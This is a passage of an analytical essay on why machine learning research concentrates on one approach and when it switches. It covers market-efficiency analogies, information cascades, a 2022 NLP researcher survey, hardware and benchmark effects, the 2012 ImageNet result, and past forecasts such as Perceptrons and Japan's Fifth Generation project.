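The economist Paul Samuelson used nearly the same mathematics to reach a result about markets in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015). He considered futures contracts, which fix a price today for goods delivered later. As Delcey explains in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Samuelson assumed that competition pushes the price of such a contract to the average value that traders expect the goods to have on delivery, given what they know. On average, traders must expect tomorrow's estimate to equal today's,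 so the price has no predictable drift. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*, and a coherent reasoner's credence is also one.

A contract might pay $100 if approach A leads the field in ten years. Traders who give A a 60% chance will pay about $60 for the contract. If they all knew the price would be $80 next month, they would buy now and push it toward $80, so only news they don't have yet can move the price.

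*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) interprets "randomly" in Samuelson's title as "unforecastable from the available information", though people often read his result as saying that prices are pure chance. Samuelson told the economist Robert Merton, in *Samuelson Interview* (2018), that he had never believed in a true random walk, in which a pea would sell for as much as a Cadillac if you waited long enough. The same distinction applies to research. What will work depends on facts about data, computers and algorithms, and someone who knows more of those facts than the field does may be able to make forecasts that the field can't.

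Samuelson's result also depends on how people feel about risk. *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis* (2013) points out that the simple martingale model requires investors to be indifferent to risk. Investors who dislike risk pay less for risky assets and earn more on them on average, so some predictability is normal even in an efficient market. Researchers who dislike risk would put less work into a risky approach than its chance of success alone justifies. An observer could then expect the approach to achieve more than its small following would suggest, though not necessarily enough to take the lead.

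### Research effort is not a price

Market prices are hard to predict because people make money by predicting them. According to *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2009), investors rush to trade on even small advantages in information, which quickly removes the opportunity to profit.

Nobody earns a comparable profit by correcting where research effort goes. A researcher who thinks that B has too few people can move to B, but that adds only one person, and the reward is a chance of credit years later. Betting against an approach is even harder. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) disputes the usual argument that prices are unpredictable. That argument depends on speculators who sell short before an expected fall, meaning that they sell borrowed shares and buy them back later at a lower price. Researchers can't sell short an approach that seems overrated.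 They can avoid it, but people who believe in it will keep joining.

Predictable patterns sometimes persist even in real markets. Peterson and Leuthold (1982), in *Using Mechanical Trading Systems to Evaluate the Weak Form Efficiency*, tested 20 simple rules on hog futures prices from 1973 to 1977. Each rule bought after the price had risen by a set amount from a low and sold after it had fallen by the same amount from a high. In an efficient market, the average profit should be zero, but all 20 rules made significant profits before commissions. This evidence is limited because the rules all used the same prices and the period was unusually turbulent, with price controls and a consumer boycott of beef. Still, if predictable patterns can last for years where traders profit from removing them, they can presumably last longer in research.

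Research effort also moves slowly, because students finish the degrees they started and laboratories keep the equipment they bought. Suppose 10% of the field works on B, and a surprising result convinces everyone that half of it should. If a fifth of the remaining gap closes each year, B's share is 18% after one year and about 37% after five. The movement toward B can then be predicted years ahead, even though nobody could have predicted the result that caused it. Researchers may also keep publishing about A for career reasons while expecting B to win. Where beliefs change before effort does, a survey of researchers' opinions could give warning of a change that doesn't yet appear in paper counts.

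### A community is not one reasoner

The proof is about one person with one set of credences. Samuelson's result is similarly restricted. Hyme notes in *A critical examination of efficient capital-market theory* that it assumes all traders have the same expectations. Researchers' expectations differ, and the average opinion of a group can move predictably even when every member's credences are coherent.

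Suppose five researchers each start with a credence of 50% that B will lead. Each runs a separate experiment, gets a result that is 1.5 times as likely if B will lead as if it won't, and moves to 60%. None expects to move further on average. When they share their results, the odds multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and all five move to 88%. An observer who already knew all five results could have predicted this.

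If the five had all gotten their evidence from the same paper, pooling it would have changed nothing. Machine learning researchers share so many results publicly that pooling probably has little effect for published work. It could have a larger effect for results that companies keep private, and the people who hold those results can foresee a change that will surprise everyone else.

Individual researchers aren't fully consistent either. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes people who became much more worried about that risk after trying a new system such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the system was better than they expected. But anyone who already expected systems that good should have been worried before trying one. A researcher may likewise accept that a method is improving steadily but not take it seriously until it wins a contest. Someone who knows that researchers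 behave like this can foresee their change of mind before they foresee it themselves.

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose researchers give the leading approach a 90% chance of lasting another decade, while 60% of past leaders in similar positions have lasted that long. The researchers expect their credence to stay at 90% on average, but an outsider who trusts the historical record expects it to fall. Neither breaks the rule. They disagree about the evidence, such as how many past cases there are and whether those cases resemble the present one.

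Samuelson came to think that markets are more accurate on small questions than on large ones. By Delcey's account, he held that the price of any individual asset is nearly unpredictable, but that the market as a whole can move far from any sensible measure of value. Something similar seems plausible in machine learning. Researchers constantly compare one transformer with another, using plenty of data. They rarely compare transformers with an approach that has had a hundredth of the effort, and when they do, the results partly reflect the difference in effort. The field could therefore usually choose well between transformers while being wrong for a long time about whether transformers are the best approach.

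### What a forecast of change has to explain

The proof shows that a person can't coherently claim both that A is the better bet on all the evidence and that the evidence will certainly come to favor B on the same question. Anyone who predicts a switch to B either already thinks B is more likely to lead at that time or should explain why the rest of the field doesn't think so yet.

A change may be foreseeable because of an outside input, such as the falling cost of computing. Suppose B would beat A if it had 100 times as much computing power as anyone can now afford, and the cost of computing halves every two years. B then becomes affordable in about thirteen years. Until then, researchers can sensibly work on A while expecting B to lead in twenty years. This is consistent with the proof, because their credence about which approach will lead in twenty years favored B from the start. Someone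 who judged the two approaches only by this year's results would not foresee the change.

The more specific a forecast is, the more explanation it needs. A forecaster in 2026 who predicts that transformers will be replaced by 2056 need only assume that leading approaches seldom last thirty years. A forecaster who also names the replacement claims to know something that people working on transformers don't know, have misjudged, or have no reason to act on yet.

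## How does the field concentrate on one approach, and what makes it switch?

In models where researchers share the credit for a successful approach, self-interest keeps some of them on less popular ones, yet machine learning researchers have repeatedly concentrated on one approach. Some causes of this concentration affect only researchers' beliefs, which new evidence can change quickly. Others make the leading approach cheaper and easier to work on, so researchers may stay with it even when they suspect a rival would be better.

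### Copying other people's choices

An information cascade starts when people reasonably give others' earlier choices more weight than their own evidence. Suppose one of two approaches, A and B, is better, and nobody knows which. Each researcher runs a private test that favors the better approach 70% of the time. They then choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a researcher trusts their own test.

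If the first two researchers choose A, the third can work out that both of their tests favored A. Even if the third researcher's own test favors B, the evidence is two to one for A, so the third also chooses A. The fourth learns nothing from that choice, because the third would have chosen A either way, so the fourth also follows the first two, as does everyone after. If the first two disagree, their tests cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

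On average, the cascade begins after three or four people have chosen, and it has a 16% chance of settling on the worse approach. If a hundred researchers pooled their test results instead, most of the results would favor the worse approach less than one time in ten thousand. A hundred people choosing A in a cascade provide only as much evidence as two test results favoring A, which support it at odds of about 5.4 to 1.

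A cascade is therefore easy to break. If someone published one result favoring B, even one no more reliable than a private test, the next researcher whose own test favored B would follow that test instead of copying others. Machine learning researchers publish their scores, which should limit copying when many people are testing the methods. They seldom publish failed attempts or their reasons for ignoring an approach, so copying probably does more harm to approaches that few people are trying.

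### A consensus that mostly didn't exist

People can also follow what they wrongly believe is the majority opinion. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing researchers conducted in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis included the 327 who had coauthored at least two recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. They made up about 5% of the researchers who met that condition. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what percentage of the qualifying researchers would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 40% to 60%.

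One statement in the survey was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but the average guess was that 47% would. This was the survey's largest gap between guessed and actual agreement.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
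|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should use more insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

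Part of the gap may come from guessing. Respondents who didn't know their colleagues' views would probably pick the middle range, which pulls the average toward 50%, and the first four gaps in the table all lie in that direction. But this can't explain the answers about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of the structure of language would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Respondents underestimated support for both views by 12 to 19 points, even though actual support was already near 50%. They apparently did overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling and underestimate their enthusiasm for the alternatives.

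More confident people did not guess more accurately. Those who were "completely confident" missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

So if a researcher worked on scaling in 2022 because about half the field seemed to believe it would be enough, they were relying on agreement that mostly didn't exist. The same mistake could also lead people who doubted scaling to keep quiet. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers not to value it. If many people do this, the published papers will seem to confirm what they wrongly believed about one another.

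The 83% who disagreed may have been wrong, and they hadn't rejected scaling as a line of research, since someone could think that scaling wouldn't solve everything and still consider it the most promising approach available. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence, a term that was left undefined.

The sample was also skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. These biases probably can't fully explain a gap as large as 30 points.

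### Shared software and skills

An approach becomes more useful as more people work on it, which economists call *increasing returns*. Its users write software for it, find the bugs and train students who can help with the next project. Correcting everyone's beliefs therefore wouldn't necessarily spread researchers across more approaches.

Suppose researchers choose between two approaches, A and B. A researcher's yearly output with either one is a fixed amount for its merit, 10 for A and 12 for B, plus 0.1 for each person already using it. A newcomer will then produce more with A whenever A has over 20 more users than B. If A gets that far ahead by luck, every later newcomer will join it, even if they all know that B would be better for everyone. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives the QWERTY keyboard as the classic case of such lock-in and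 suggests that deep learning benefits from a similar feedback loop.

Researchers in natural language processing have described this loop. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. One recalled spending "like 90% of our time re-implementing papers". After most of the field moved to a few shared deep learning libraries, new students needed weeks instead of six months to get started. Several interviewees strongly disliked the programming language Python but used it for most of their work because the tools they needed existed only in that language.

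Gururaja and colleagues compare these tools to hidden funding for any project they suit. Pretrained models added to the effect, because people began to share the same models as well as the same libraries. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in one year, and the higher figure was 27%, for the paper that introduced the transformer. No earlier method had been cited so widely, though a paper can cite BERT without using it.

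Researchers' skills affect which problems they choose and how they explain failure. Dotan and Milli (2020) observe in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that people committed to deep learning try to extend it to causal and logical reasoning, where other methods have often been better. When deep learning does badly, they can blame a shortage of data or computing power and keep the approach. This can be sensible, since more data and computing power have often helped, but it also means researchers take longer to count a failure against the approach itself.

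### Hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is the long delay before neural networks succeeded. Researchers had most of what they needed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how to change each connection in a network to reduce the error. They had also combined it with convolutional networks, the design that later won in image recognition.

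Training a deep network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s did this badly, because they worked through instructions one after another and exchanged data with memory through a single channel. Most of the specialized computers completed in that decade, such as the Connection Machine and the computers of Japan's fifth-generation project, suited logic programs in LISP and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI, which were cumbersome for writing neural networks.

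Graphics processors, which manufacturers developed for video games and animation, carry out many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on them. Hooker compares two projects to show how much this mattered. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

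Hardware can protect an established approach in the same way. A new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have customers. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which researchers designed to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that if designers build chips around transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several steps, may never get efficient hardware.

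The capsule network example shows that unusual ideas take more resources to test, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have prevailed on other hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. The word "lottery" also exaggerates the role of chance. Researchers had argued in the 1980s that neural networks would need massive parallel computing, though they couldn't have known that the video game industry would provide it cheaply.

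Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which would help create a market for the chips. Influencing hardware is easier when an approach already makes money. Researchers had to run neural networks on hardware made for games until the networks were commercially successful. Companies began designing chips for neural networks on a large scale only after that.

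### Benchmarks

For a long time the field had no agreed way to compare approaches. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), this changed in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to define concrete prediction problems, release data for them and score each program on examples its makers hadn't seen. A modern benchmark adds a public leaderboard. A good score is evidence that a program will do well on new examples of the same kind, but concluding that it is better at, for example, recognizing images in general requires further assumptions.

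In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning's dominance, which they call an "epistemic monoculture". They credit the concentration on ever-larger models with great achievements, but also blame it for slow progress on explaining what models do, on ethical harms and on energy use. Leaderboards usually don't measure any of these. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI research, where a single number lets researchers agree quickly, with sciences that rely on peer review and citations, where agreement forms much more gradually and takes several values into account.

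Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered when the community was so small that everyone knew one another, and researchers judged a system by a demonstration. DARPA funded work then without asking for specific results. One interviewee said that after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency wanted to see scores every year. Some thought this had held back ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks until 2011. Others thought scores had helped the field drop methods that were elegant but worked badly.

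Small differences in benchmark scores often mean little. On a test of 1,000 examples, the scores of two methods that are each right 90% of the time will differ by at least two percentage points about one time in seven, if their errors are independent. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should reward ideas instead of small gains on leaderboards, cites evidence that chance variation between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report. A high score can still bring considerable rewards. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark.

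Despite these problems, benchmarks have mostly identified methods that kept working elsewhere. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers published test data that statisticians would have kept secret, and benchmarks still worked. Benchmarks can also draw researchers away from a dominant approach. A researcher with an unpopular method doesn't have to persuade colleagues that it is plausible if it wins by a wide margin on a test they already accept.

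### Companies' computing power and staff

Dotan and Milli cite OpenAI's estimate that the computation used to train landmark AI systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months afterwards. At the faster rate, computation grows more than tenfold each year, which few universities could afford for long. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues worried that the field was creating "an upper class of AI" whose models other people could build on but not reproduce.

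Companies influence AI research out of proportion to the number of papers they publish. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of institutional participation in AI preprints, roughly ten times their share in other subjects. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. Papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Company papers still received about twice as many citations when the researchers adjusted for year, number of institutions and topic.

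About 60% of company papers also had a university coauthor. The universities that worked with companies most often, such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, also studied a relatively narrow range of topics. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies steer academic work through these partnerships, but didn't test this. Companies might instead prefer partners who already do similar research. The figures stop in August 2020, and newer papers would omit any research that companies have since chosen not to publish.

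In the 2022 survey, 82% of researchers thought that industry was more likely than academia to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and 74% thought that private firms had too much influence. Academics were more likely to hold the second view (82%) than people in industry (58%).

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million preprints from all sciences, picked out the ones on AI, and used a statistical method to sort the words in their abstracts into more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in three ways.

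*Balance* measures how evenly research is spread over topics. One version sums the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means more concentration. Three topics with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.66, while three equal topics give 0.33. The *Rao–Stirling* measure also accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between them, which is larger if the topics rarely appear in the same papers. The *Weitzman* measure uses only the distances, so an unusual topic counts fully even if hardly anyone works on it.

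Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then leveled off from 2017, as measured by both balance and the Rao–Stirling measure. On the Weitzman measure, both changes mostly came earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of selecting papers and finding topics, diversity again rose and then stagnated, and in some versions it fell. They describe these results as broadly consistent with a narrowing, which seems a little strong for a rise followed by a plateau.

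Topics are also an imperfect guide to approaches. If researchers in vision, translation and medicine all replace their own methods with deep learning, their methods become more alike even though their topics may still differ. Klinger and colleagues link the early rise in diversity to the spread of deep learning into new settings. Their data also show a declining share for topics associated with symbolic AI, and a slight decline for statistical methods outside deep learning. The field could therefore have covered a wider range of subjects while concentrating on one approach.

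Company research was clearly less diverse than research from other institutions, scoring lower on every measure in repeated samples of 1,000 papers. It favored language, vision, advertising and computing infrastructure over health, ethics and symbolic methods. The evidence is weaker for individual organizations, where the difference between companies and others was at least twice its standard error in only 5 of 18 regressions. In most of those regressions, diversity within organizations also rose slightly over time. If that rise is real, stagnating diversity in the field as a whole would mean that organizations were becoming more alike.

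### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labeled images. From 2010 to 2017, its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 classes. According to Dotan and Milli, nobody entered a deep learning system in the first two years, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012, the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014, nearly all entries used deep learning.

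Neural networks had produced good results before AlexNet's victory. A team led by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer vision contests with them between May 2011 and September 2012, and they had produced promising results in speech recognition too. None of these results had an effect comparable to AlexNet's.

One difference was the amount of data. The older PASCAL VOC contest had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, whereas ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. When ImageNet's creators presented the collection in 2009, some researchers asked why anyone would try thousands of kinds of object before programs could recognize one kind well. Winning on such a large and varied set was better evidence that a method would work on images in general. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a lot of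 stigma around deep learning, and that people changed their minds only after seeing striking results on a benchmark they understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

Dotan and Milli argue that the result couldn't by itself establish which method was better, because the ranking of methods depends on how much data and computing power the test allows. Suppose method A makes 20% errors after training on ten thousand images and 15% after a million, while B makes 30% and 5%. Choosing B means deciding that the million-image test is the one that matters. It also favors organizations that can afford the data and computers, and puts accuracy ahead of privacy and energy use. If all entrants had been limited to the same small amount of computing power, the field might have switched later.

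This shows that the field's standards changed along with its methods, but it doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Anyone who needed an image classifier had good reason to want fewer errors, and large datasets were becoming easier to get. In 2012, researchers could only guess that deep learning's advantage would carry over to other problems. Its later success with speech and language was better evidence of that than ImageNet alone.

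Conferences took longer to change than the contest. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) for work on deep learning. Within a few years it became one of the three most influential machine learning conferences, alongside ICML and NeurIPS. Bao and colleagues took the ten most distinctive terms from each abstract and compared how often they appeared at ICLR and at the two older conferences. The differences shrank over the following decade, and the terms that had been most typical of ICLR became more common at the other two. Reviewers may have come to prefer deep learning, or authors may have sent the same kind of paper to all three.

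### Who changed direction?

In the latest version of Bao and colleagues' study, from October 2026, the "established" researchers who adapted slowly to deep learning are mainly those who published more. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence on a 100-point scale, while ranking ten percentile points higher in citations was associated with only 0.15 more. Researchers who wrote with long-standing collaborators also changed less.

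These estimates compare each researcher with the same person in other years. They show that people stay closer to their earlier work after a productive year, but they don't directly show that famous researchers adapt more slowly than obscure ones. Some prominent researchers, including the founders of ICLR, led the move to deep learning. People whose work was already close to deep learning before 2013 published more afterwards, and they had less need to change.

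The citation penalty for persistence was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew. By 2022, ten extra points of persistence went with a citation rank about 2.8 percentile points lower. Researchers who judged by their own citations would have had almost no warning for the first three years. About four-fifths of the penalty remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, so it wasn't just a result of working on unfashionable topics.

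Another test compared 926 pairs of researchers who had been similar before 2013. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year than their matches. Their citation rank was about one point lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore links persistence more firmly to output than to citations.

Most researchers made only moderate changes. About 60% of the yearly records after 2012 fell between 25 and 50 on the persistence scale, although average citation rank kept rising as persistence fell below 25. Teams that kept publishing at the two older conferences added more new coauthors after 2013, so some researchers probably learned deep learning from collaborators rather than alone.

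The presence of leading scientists can also hold a field back. Bao and colleagues cite research by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019), who found that outsiders move into a field after one of its star scientists dies. In machine learning, newcomers got a similar opening while established researchers were still active, because deep learning had made the older expertise less valuable. Incumbents' position matters in both studies, but the sizes of the effects aren't comparable because Azoulay and colleagues studied the deaths of scientists and Bao and colleagues studied a change in methods.

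Researchers' age may affect their willingness to switch approaches less than their professional position does. In geology, senior scientists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones did, perhaps because they risked less by doing so. Among the machine learning researchers studied, neither output nor citation rank declined over their careers.

### Evidence, resources or generations?

Evidence seems to have triggered the 2012 switch, but it had to come from a test that most of the field took seriously. Otherwise the contest wins of 2011 should have had more effect. The speed of the change also fits an information cascade, in which a large majority can adopt a view based on little evidence and one public result can change their minds.

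The switch also required computing power and data. Deep networks had been impractical on ordinary processors, and AlexNet depended on both graphics processors and a very large dataset. But researchers were already training neural networks on graphics processors by the mid-2000s, several years before the field switched. These resources made convincing evidence possible, but they didn't determine when the field would accept it.

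ImageNet entries changed within two years, too quickly for retirements and deaths to explain. Newcomers could have contributed much more to the change because the field was growing so fast. Suppose 1,000 researchers all work on approach A, the field grows by 30% a year, and every newcomer chooses approach B. After three years, 54% of the field works on B, although nobody has left A. Klinger and colleagues found that 94% of the AI papers in their collection appeared after 2012. Most AI research has therefore been done at a time when beginners could start with deep learning without giving up any earlier expertise.

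Smaller switches happen more often. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a new method arriving every few years. Researchers first apply it to every available task, a stage one interviewee called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy results run out, more people study the method's flaws or look for something different, and eventually another method restarts the cycle. Moving from one deep learning design to another is relatively easy because researchers can keep their software libraries, hardware and much of their knowledge. Leaving deep learning would mean giving up more of these, and some interviewees doubted that reviewers would allow it. One said that anyone who tried to break with the current paradigm would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days".

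These interviews cover only people who had succeeded well enough to stay in the field, mostly in North America. People who left after failing to publish unusual work might describe a stronger barrier, or their ideas might not have worked.

The earlier move from symbolic AI toward machine learning had a different trigger. Freiesleben and Zezulka give part of the credit to DARPA, which had the money and authority to make scores on unseen data the normal test of progress. Machine learning methods improve by fitting data, so they suited that test better than hand-written rules did. The results favoring machine learning accumulated after the funder had changed what counted as good evidence.

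## How did forecasts made before 2012 turn out?

Between the 1950s and 2011, researchers and one national government made several well-documented forecasts about which approach to AI would succeed. The forecasters usually explained their reasons, so these cases are useful evidence about why such forecasts fail. They can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, because they are famous failures.

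The table compares the main cases with persistence forecasts. Where a forecast was about something other than the leading approach, such as funding, the persistence forecast is that the situation would not change.

| Made in | Forecast | Result | Persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Neural networks with several trained layers will lead nowhere | Wrong by 1986 | Symbolic AI keeps the lead: right for 20 years, wrong for 30 |
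| 1982 | By the early 1990s, the new generation of computers will run on logic programming | Wrong | Conventional computers stay standard: right |
| 1984 | AI funding could collapse within about five years | Mostly happened | Funding holds up: wrong |
| 1995 | By 2000, theory will explain why large neural networks work | Wrong | They remain unexplained: right |
| 1995 | By 2005, nobody sensible will use neural networks like those of 1995 | Wrong | People still use them: right |
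| About 2008 | Language research may return to explicit linguistic structure in the 2010s | Wrong | Learning from data stays dominant: right |

### Multilayer perceptrons, 1969

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which was funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, presented it to reporters in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how a computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was correct in 97 out of 100 trials. It judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt nevertheless predicted that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names. This came true, but he gave no date, and it took about half a century and networks with many trained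 layers.

Reporters exaggerated the prospects of symbolic AI too. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, so the quotation is not a good example of a failed forecast.

Minsky had worked on neural networks in the 1950s. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes him as saying that he gave them up because either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford a machine like that. In the 1960s, he and the mathematician Seymour Papert began working out what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

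Minsky and Papert studied a perceptron with a layer of "association units", each of which took input from some of the points in an image, and an output unit that computed a weighted sum of those units' signals. Learning could change only the weights in that sum. Minsky and Papert required each association unit to take input from only a small part of the image because, they argued, the machine would otherwise not really be combining local pieces of information.

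A machine with one trained layer can't compute some very simple functions, such as exclusive-or, which is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, whatever the weights.

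Exclusive-or is the smallest case of *parity*, the problem of telling whether the number of active points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point of the image. For a perceptron to tell whether a figure in a 100-by-100 image is in one piece, some units must take input from many hundreds of points. Each association unit in Rosenblatt's own machine could take input from at most 40 of the 400 points.

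These proofs are correct, but Olazaran distinguishes them from what Minsky and Papert wrote about perceptrons with more than one trained layer. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output is enough to compute exclusive-or. The added unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If the output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, its total is 0 for no inputs, 1 for one input and 0 for two, which is correct in each case. Neural network researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no procedure that let a machine learn the weights of such a network.

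Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension of perceptrons to many layers was sterile. This was a guess based on about ten years in which nobody had found a good method for training multilayer networks. They did not prove that no such method could exist. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their judgment, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in these networks.

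Opponents also questioned whether the proofs mattered in practice. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are bad at judging parity too. They have to count the points one by one, so a model of human perception needn't judge parity at a glance. According to Hardt and Recht, pragmatic researchers added the exclusive-or of two inputs as another input to their linear methods.

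Minsky and Papert's guess looked good for fifteen years. Paul Werbos described a version of backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated the method convincingly, and interest in neural networks grew quickly. Minsky and Papert had expected progress to depend on a theorem, but backpropagation turned out to be useful even though no theorem guaranteed that it would find the best weights.

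It is hard to tell how far the forecast in *Perceptrons* was self-fulfilling. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers in the mid-1960s "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert admitted in 1988 to some hostility behind the research. Papert's *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, tells the story as a parable in which the "artificial" sister wants all of Lord DARPA's research money and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her "natural" sister. If the book persuaded funders, it also reduced the number of people looking for the missing learning procedure.

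But the book can't have started the decline. By Liu's account, the group at the Stanford Research Institute had already turned to symbolic AI around 1965, and Bernard Widrow's group had moved to adaptive filters, which clean up signals. In the "official" version of the story, the book showed that neural networks could make no progress. Olazaran (1996) attributes this version to the growing authority of symbolic AI, whose supporters benefited from it.

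A forecaster in 1969 who predicted only that symbolic AI would keep its lead would have been right for the next two decades, judging by Cardon and colleagues' citation counts. Minsky and Papert also made a claim about what was possible, which turned out to be wrong.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations were built with vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The fifth was supposed to reason over large stores of knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language.

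The planners chose logic programming as the project's foundation. In this form of symbolic AI, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the machine draws conclusions from them without being given the steps. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out who someone's grandparents are. The choice was sensible because companies were interested in expert systems at the time, and the planners expected logic programs to suit parallel machines, since many processors can in principle search through different rules at once.

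The project produced parallel computers and a programming language for them, at a cost of more than 50 billion yen (roughly $400 million), but hardly anyone outside the project adopted them. When it ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) reprints a list of AI setbacks from Wikipedia, which includes the "quiet disappearance" of the project's original goals in the 1990s.

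The project bet that symbolic AI would keep its lead and that specialized logic machines would replace conventional computers. The first bet was a persistence forecast, and it was roughly correct until 1992. The second failed because ordinary microprocessors were improving very quickly, and their makers could spread the cost of each new design over millions of customers. By the time a specialized machine was ready, a cheap workstation could run the same programs nearly as well. Faster hardware also did little to solve the harder problem of getting enough reliable knowledge into the machine.

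The planners were right that AI would eventually need massively parallel hardware. But graphics processors, which later met that need, helped neural networks much more than logic programs, so even a correct forecast about hardware could lead to choosing the wrong approach.

### The warning about AI funding, 1984

The Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments. In 1983, DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large program that included work on self-driving military vehicles. Companies were also investing in expert systems and in Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI.

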